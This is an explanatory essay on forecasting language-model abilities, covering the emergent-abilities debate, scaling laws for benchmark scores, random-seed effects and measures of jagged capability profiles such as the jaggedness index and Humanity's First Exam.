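In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern at 68 billion.

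A failed test can mislead a forecaster. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's largest version did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the proposed change in design.

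In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the tests. If an answer has L tokens and a test gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting one token right. The formula assumes that errors are independent. They admit this isn't true, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones.

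The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 steps:

| Success rate per step | Average steps correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19.0 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The values in the middle column rise gradually. In the last column, scores stay near zero until the rate per step passes about 0.80, then climb from 12% at a rate of 0.90 to 82% at 0.99. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.08% will most likely score zero on 500 questions, and a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability.

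Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The models improved smoothly with size when scored by how many digits were wrong, rather than requiring a perfect answer. Even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict scoring once the researchers used many more questions. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Its tasks used 39 main scoring methods, but the jumps that earlier researchers had labelled by hand appeared under only four. Exact match and multiple choice accounted for more than 92% of these jumps.

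That last figure needs some care, since many of the jumps will appear under a popular scoring method whatever causes them. The arithmetic experiments are stronger evidence, because the jump disappeared when the same model outputs were scored differently.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They measured loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it couldn't be used to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long string entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold, since an option gets full credit as soon as it becomes the most likely one. When they rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice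 results using the probabilities the model gave each option, those jumps disappeared as well.

A person who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, so the strict score is often the one that matters. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden gain in usefulness can come from a gradual change in the model, which a forecaster may be able to track. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer goes further and says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

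The experiments do not show that abilities can be forecast before training, because the researchers found the smooth curves afterwards, for tasks they already knew about. A forecaster would have to choose the task and the right measure in advance, and then predict the success rate per step very precisely. On a 200-step task, a success rate of 99% per step gives a 13% chance of finishing, and 99.5% gives 37%.

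### Runs that learn a skill and runs that don't

Both sides of the dispute usually had one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. In one experiment, the models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. There were 200 models at each size, and at many sizes they fell into two clusters, those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly couldn't.

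As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably see a jump too, and where it appeared would depend on luck. Suppose 30% of runs learn a skill at one size and 70% at the next size up. With one run at each size, there is a 49% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, and a 9% chance of the reverse.

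To check whether strict scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues also replaced it with a continuous measure based on loss. The two clusters remained, which is evidence against the view that every jump is an artefact of scoring. The results also count against the idea that a skill appears at one fixed size. Models with a single layer never learned the longer sums, but some runs did at three layers, well below the size at which most runs did.

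Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the study approximated this with a smaller experiment. It took a Qwen model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on a mix of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each mix was tested with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some models scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times the size scored roughly 25% or more with every seed.

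The models in the lower cluster had mostly failed to learn to reply with one of the four letters, so the experiment tests a fairly shallow skill, and the models are tiny by current standards. Across the 80 seeds, though, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while the loss on the exam questions formed separate clusters. A forecaster could have predicted the training loss of any of these runs quite well without knowing which runs would learn to reply with one of the four letters.

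In such a case the seed causally determines the outcome in advance, but nobody can predict the outcome from the seed. The best available forecast is a probability, and estimating it requires training many models of the same size, which developers can afford only when the models are small.

### Forecasting scores on single tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores on ordinary benchmarks follow a simple law. A downstream task is one people care about for its own sake, such as answering exam questions, rather than predicting the next token. They took 46 such tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and plotted each score against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, lay close to a straight line. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss improved, some rose and fell, some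 were very noisy or had no trend, and some jumped.

They also found that small choices could change the result. In one comparison, measuring loss on program code instead of web text reversed which of two training sets seemed better for answering questions about a conversation. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean trend in another team's. The teams used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

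The 39% describes one set of models, and the figure for other models could be higher or lower. Lourie and colleagues show that testing a wider range of models can reveal a trend where none was visible. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but Gadre and colleagues' wider range of models revealed one.

Gadre and colleagues reported that the average error over many tasks followed a fairly simple law. The average can be regular even if most of the tasks aren't, because tasks with more error than their trend predicts tend to offset tasks with less.

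Single tasks also look more regular when one team controls the whole experiment. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion weights. For models with 20 training tokens per weight, they found that accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks followed

−log(Q) = A / C^α

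which has the same form as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the score so that guessing counted as zero. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, for example, ten times the compute would bring it to about 65%, and a hundred times to about 76%.

The formula, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the scores of larger ones, which used up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Forecasting the score directly from compute worked better than forecasting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because the errors from those two steps add up.

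These results are consistent with the 39%. Krajewski and colleagues kept the recipe fixed, fitted a curve that suits scores between zero and one, and extrapolated a fairly short distance. They also fitted each curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. So their formula can forecast how an ability will grow once small models show some of it, but, like OpenAI's, it can't forecast when an ability will first appear.

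### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

Two models pre-trained with the same compute may score very differently, because developers can change a model's scores after pre-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the scores of about 5,000 existing models, tested about 2,000 more, and fitted a curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute exceed. The curve is S-shaped and levels off at high compute.

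Their example is a budget of 10^24 basic arithmetic operations. That is about what Olmo 3 used, by the common estimate of six operations per weight per token.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Drifted somewhat |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% | Yes |
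| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

To test whether the curves hold for newer models, Zhang and colleagues grouped the models into four periods, ending in March 2025, then fitted a curve to the models from one period and checked it against those from the next. If the curve is right, 98% of the newer models should score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98%.

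A curve that was much too high would still pass this test, because all the newer models would fall below it, and 100% is within 2 points of 98%. The test is good at detecting curves that are too low, which is the mistake a safety team would worry about most. On a measure that also penalises curves for being too high, the S-shaped curve had about 21% less error than a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps to predict the best scores, but much of the accuracy comes from knowing how well recent models have done.

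The curve for mathematics went out of date because developers found better methods of post-training. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data covers. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. The 54% for mathematics in the table comes from a single fit that ignores dates, so it is too low for models made now.

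They also compared each curve with newer models only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. The results show that the best score for a given budget can stay stable for some months, but not that anyone can forecast the scores of a model larger than all earlier ones.

### Signals that say more than average loss

Two studies from 2026 look for better predictors than average loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict each token in worked solutions to hard problems. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial step in someone else's solution. Ordinary scoring would miss this, because the model's own answer is still wrong.

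They computed 80 measures of this kind, such as how often a model's first choice matched the expert's on rare tokens, and used combinations of them to rank 18 models on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. On tests they had not used to choose the combination, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave a correlation of 0.36. They also used the measures to extrapolate accuracy from early in a training run over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods.

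Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced simple formulas with a small neural network trained to forecast task scores from the scores so far and the losses on 256,000 separate tokens. After the first 20% of a run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. The usual S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. A version of the network given only the average loss did worse, so averaging seems to discard useful information.

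Most of these forecasts need an existing model or a training run already under way. A developer could use them to stop a disappointing run early, but not to decide whether to start it. The exception is forecasting which training data will work best. Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank 25 possible training sets for a model with a billion weights. Their rankings were about as accurate as those from testing small models on the benchmarks directly, and took about one ten-thousandth of the compute.

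### A jump in cybersecurity

Forecasters outside AI companies rarely know how much compute a new model used, so they often extrapolate from how scores have changed over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, and scores on it had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored at a level the line would have reached around November, about 7 months later (90% interval: 3 to 13 months).

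Such a jump can be measured only roughly, even afterwards, as the width of the interval shows. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months that overlaps the other model's. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and the gap between the two models became clear only when researchers released harder ones.

The jump was uneven even within cybersecurity. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was a large advance at this but less sure that it was at finding new flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the searching. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw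 and raised four false alarms.

A trend over time doesn't show whether a model did better than its scaling law predicted or its developer just spent more, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to tell. An early version of the same model scored very close to GPT-5.5, so much of the gain may have come late in development.

### What a developer could write down in advance

Suppose a developer plans a training run with five times the compute of its largest so far, on the same mix of data. It can forecast the final loss with some confidence. It can probably forecast the average score over a dozen familiar benchmarks to within a few percentage points, and most of the individual scores nearly as well, if its smaller models already do better than chance. It can also use other developers' models to estimate the best score that good post-training is likely to reach, though its estimate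 for mathematics will probably be too low.

A developer has much less evidence for forecasting performance on a task that its small models always fail. If the task can be broken into steps, the developer might forecast the success rate on each step and multiply the rates. If success depends on the random seed, it can forecast only a probability of success. Developers also usually change the data or add new training tasks between generations, which makes even forecasts for familiar benchmarks less reliable.

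Predicting when models will acquire an ability is harder still, because the formulas take compute, not time, as their input. A forecaster also has to predict how much companies will spend, which methods they will invent and which skills they will choose to train.

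## What jagged performance is and how it is measured

Two models can have the same average score across a dozen benchmarks but fail at different tasks. A model's capability profile is its measured performance across many kinds of task. Jaggedness is how uneven that profile is compared with a reference profile, usually the human one.

The definition of jagged performance includes a comparison with humans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own AI research, and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). These two figures don't prove that the agents are jagged, because human engineers may also find the coding much harder than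 the checks.

### What jaggedness isn't

Suppose a tester asks a model to solve algebra problems and to count the mugs in photographs of kitchens. If the model does much better than most people at algebra and much worse at counting mugs, its performance is jagged. If it is equally far below the human average at both, it is weak but not jagged, because its scores across the tasks have the same shape as human scores.

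A chess program can't attempt either task. It is narrow, meaning it does few kinds of task. A jagged model may attempt everything and do most of it well.

A model is unreliable at a task if it gets the same question right on some tries and wrong on others, for example if it counts the mugs in one photograph correctly seven times out of ten. It would still have a smooth profile if it were equally unreliable at everything people do equally well. A jagged model can also be perfectly consistent, always getting the algebra right and the mug count wrong.

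A model's performance can also depend on how a task is worded. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes a user whose model fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". The task is the same, so the failure doesn't show that the model is bad at addition.

A tester who asks each question only once can't tell why the system got one wrong. A wrong count could come from a real weakness at counting, chance, or the wording of the question. The tester has to repeat and reword the question to find out which.

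Many writers use "jagged" more loosely. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, includes cases where a small change in phrasing or formatting turns a right answer into a wrong one. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other meanings from recent papers, such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones on some benchmarks, and accuracy falling when a model reasons longer.

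### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The idea of jagged performance is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at tasks adults find hard, such as intelligence tests and checkers, but had great trouble matching a one-year-old's perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In 2020 GPT-3's developers found a similar mismatch within a single model, which handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

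The current name comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023. In their experiment, AI helped management consultants with some tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. The frontier is the boundary of what AI can do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that Gans credits the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

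The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox was ever an established fact. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested it empirically and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and nobody finds them paradoxical. Testing the claim would require a sample of tasks that researchers hadn't picked for being surprising, and a way to measure people and machines on the same scale.

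### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose such a scale. The team, at Google DeepMind, first converts a model's score on each task into a distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how much those scores vary. A z of 1 means that the model scored one standard deviation above the human average.

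Some models are so far above people at a task that one enormous z would swamp everything else. The team therefore clips each value at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values z′ across the N tasks:

J = √[ Σ(z′ − mean of z′)² / N ]

J lies between 0 and C. It is 0 when the model is equally far from the human average on every task, whether above or below, so it measures only the shape of the profile.

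Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two tests. The first is the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems. People average 6.24 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. People average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

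| Model | Mathematics | z | Visual reasoning | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, J is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its profile is smoother because visual reasoning improved more.

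### How much the index depends on its ingredients

Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to show the method, and the numbers depend heavily on the choice of tasks. If the profile contained nine mathematics tests like AIME and one visual test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90 with no change to the model. If the original pair were kept and a third task added on which both models were two standard deviations below people, J would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would become slightly more jagged than the older one.

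No neutral list of tasks exists for measuring how uneven a system's abilities are. Morris and colleagues suggest three sources: psychologists' categories of human cognitive ability, of which there are about ten to twenty at the top level; practical skills, of which one European database lists about 14,000; and the jobs people give to models. The cognitive categories make a short and fairly principled list, but it may omit skills that people don't have. Usage data are closer to what matters economically, but usage changes quickly.

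A clipping limit of 3 does not change the results in the example, because no value is that extreme. With a limit of 2, J stays at 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and falls to 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro. Clipping matters more for models far above the human range. A model four standard deviations above people at one task and forty above them at another would get a J of 0 with a limit of 3. That may be acceptable to someone looking for weaknesses, but it hides the extreme strengths that a safety tester wants to find.

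The highest possible z also differs between the tests. A perfect score gives a z of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because the human average on ARC-AGI-1 is closer to full marks. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would therefore have a J of 0.47, even though its answers would show no weakness on either test.

The biggest problem with the example is that it compares the models with two different groups of people. The mathematics figures come from people who took AIME, most of whom are very good at mathematics, while the visual figures describe people in general. If ordinary adults solved one AIME problem on average, with a standard deviation of one, both models would hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would rise to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

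J also treats one standard deviation in mathematics as equal to one in visual reasoning. But a standard deviation measures how much people differ, which isn't necessarily how much harder the task has become. With IQ, for example, *General capability* says that the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

Changing the clipping limit or the mathematics reference group changes J, but Gemini 3 Pro remains the smoother model. Adding a task can reverse that ranking. A published J therefore means little without the profile used to calculate it. The profile is usually more useful than J because it shows where the weaknesses are.

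### Humanity's First Exam

The index needs tasks that models do badly, and these have become harder to find. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect questions that people find easy and leading models still get wrong. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

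The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants with small changes, such as different names or layout, that should not affect the difficulty. The Google researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools. From these runs they estimated how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

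| Model | Single attempts correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematical and rule-following tasks | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
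| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-fold test. Some drop is inevitable because one mistake fails a whole family. If Gemini 4 Neon's errors had been spread evenly and independently over all attempts, it would have passed about 59% of families. It passed 85.8% because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts.

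Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from prompts it got right only sometimes. The benchmark's headline score therefore combines unreliability with gaps in ability.

The gaps can be very small. In most families where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it failed on just one of the four prompts and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, a human checker had found the four prompts equivalent, yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11.

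Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). This is partly because 58% of the benchmark's prompts include a picture, but by those figures models still erred about twice as often on prompts with pictures as on prompts with only text. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors by cause. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, and put the visual share at 72%.

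Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its sixteen-fold score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

### How far the exam's design affects the result

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. With these 20 attempts, a question that models fail 3% of the time had about a 46% chance of being kept, while one they fail 0.1% of the time had a 2% chance. They filtered the variants in a similar way, with seven models. The benchmark therefore leaves out most of the easy questions that models almost never get wrong, so its scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

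The selection matters less for comparing models with each other. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the team had finished collecting questions, so the filter hadn't selected for their mistakes. They still failed on some of the same material, which suggests that these weaknesses persist from one generation to the next.

To measure human performance, the team had four people answer each original question with pen and paper, then dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. On the remaining questions, 90.8% of human answers were correct. But the team had used these same answers to choose the questions, so a new group would probably do slightly worse. On the larger set, before this filter and a check for ambiguous wording, people got 80.3% right.

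On single attempts, 12 of the 18 models scored above the human accuracy of 90.8%. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them to answer each question four times. If human errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time, which is lower than the scores of 17 of the models. Human errors probably aren't independent, and someone who understands a question may well get it right every time. But without the same measurements for people, the 16-answer scores can't show that models are less reliable than people on these tasks.

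The better evidence of jaggedness is that people and models did best on different kinds of task. People were most accurate on vision questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). The models had the reverse order, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

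Some of that reversal may also come from the filter. To make a good model fail, a text puzzle may have to be so long and fiddly that people get it wrong too, whereas a simple picture of overlapping keys is enough. The correlation would probably be weaker in a random sample of easy questions.

### Whether errors follow human difficulty

A 2024 study by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their co-authors seems at first to contradict the exam results. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text-editing tasks. They measured difficulty by features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, then adjusted these measures to match how often people expected the average person to fail.

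With very few exceptions, the models made more mistakes on problems that people find harder. People can therefore use their own sense of difficulty to guess which of two sums a model is more likely to get wrong.

Both results can be true, because the 2024 study compared questions within one kind of task and the exam compared different kinds. Long sums are harder than short ones for both people and models, but a model may still be worse at counting keys than at logical deduction, even though people find counting easier. Jaggedness in the strict sense concerns comparisons between different kinds of task.

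But Zhou and colleagues also found hardly any level of difficulty at which the models answered reliably. The models made some mistakes even on the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% of those right. The exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. These models date from 2020 to 2023, before reasoning models. Today's best models make far fewer simple mistakes, but the results of Humanity's First Exam show that they still make some.

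### Scales for abilities

A benchmark score depends on the mix of questions as well as the model. A score of 70% on one reasoning test may require more ability than 90% on another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by rating each question separately.

Researchers wrote 18 scales for rating how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above. With each step up, about a tenth as many people are meant to be able to answer the question, so roughly one person in ten can answer a level 2 question and one in a thousand can answer a level 4 question. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those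 of five human raters.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One of the 15 models in the study, a 14-billion-weight model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, need only levels 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model got 90.5% of the benchmark right. It got 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so someone who looked at only one of them could conclude that the model reasons very well or hardly at all.

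The unevenness in the profiles followed a pattern. Abilities that depend on knowledge improved mainly with model size. Reasoning models did better at logic, quantities and, perhaps surprisingly, understanding people's minds.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They scored the predictions with AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. The ratings scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on tasks the predictor wasn't trained on and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text did about equally well on familiar questions but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

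These figures suggest that much of the failure that looks random follows from the demands of the question. The predictions are still far from certain, since at 0.75 a quarter of those pairs come out in the wrong order. The scales also cover only text, so they can't predict failures at counting objects in a picture. The team used the rule about one person in ten or a thousand as a guide when writing the scales, but hasn't yet calibrated it by testing people.

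### Whether jaggedness is only a human point of view

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A critic could go further and argue that it isn't a property of models at all. If a pocket calculator were the standard of comparison, people would look very jagged, since they can recognise a friend in a crowd but can't multiply two seven-digit numbers in their heads.

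The critic is right that a profile of abilities is jagged only relative to a reference, but that doesn't make the measurement arbitrary. Once someone has chosen the human profile as the reference, whether a model differs from it is a matter of fact. People also have a good reason to choose it, because they have spent their lives learning which human skills go together, and a model is likely to violate the expectations they have formed. For example, anyone who can win a mathematics competition can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, so an employer would never think to check.

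A different reference may be better for other purposes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, gives models an overall score and separate scores for fields such as mathematics. All these scores are on the same scale, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. The reference is therefore other models. This helps a buyer choose between models, but it can't reveal a weakness that all models share, and the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam may be largely of that kind.

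Another objection is that people are uneven too. Morris and colleagues agree, so they compare models with the average of a group rather than with any one person. That average also has peaks and valleys, and a model with the same ones counts as smooth.

That reply leaves out how jagged an individual person would be on the same index. A mathematician 2.5 standard deviations above average in mathematics and half a standard deviation below average in visual reasoning has a J of 1.50, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If people's scores on the two tests follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would be at least as jagged as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 400 would be at least as jagged as Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no correlation, the shares would be 20% and 3%.

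A J above zero doesn't by itself show that a model is more uneven than people are. To show that, testers would need to compare its J with the J values of individual people on the same tasks, using the same reference group for each task.

### How scores can rise together while profiles stay uneven

Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, even though each model's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

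Such results have led researchers to look for a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for most of the differences in scores, as psychologists have done with human intelligence tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, places every model and every benchmark on one scale, so that a model scores well on benchmarks that are easy for its level. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks.

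A correlation between two benchmarks compares models with each other, whereas jaggedness compares tasks within one model. The two can be independent, as an invented example shows:

| | Algebra | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 75% | 30% |
| Model C | 90% | 40% |
| Average person | 50% | 95% |

Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly across the three models, so one number per model would be enough to reproduce every score. But all three models are better than people at algebra and far worse at counting. Taking 20 points off every model's counting score would make them all more jagged without changing the correlation.

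Comparing models from a wide span of years also raises the correlations. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings may differ much more between benchmarks that cover only models released within a few months of each other.

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and another found one that same year. The number depends on which models and tests a researcher includes, much as J depends on the choice of tasks.

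In its own analysis, Epoch AI found signs of a second factor, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness".

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. There may be one deep ability that improves performance on everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would make benchmark scores rise together. The second factor is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

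## Why the boundary is irregular

In the 15-puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers run in order from 1 to 15. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer to solve the puzzle. The network solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards but failed on a board that was one move from finished.

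Bhatia controlled all the training data, so the cause is much easier to trace than in a commercial model. He had an ordinary program solve a million random boards and recorded each solution as a line of text, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one for each tile moved and a full stop at the end. The network learned to predict the next token. On 3,000 random boards, it matched the program's moves exactly on 2,996, solved two another way and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

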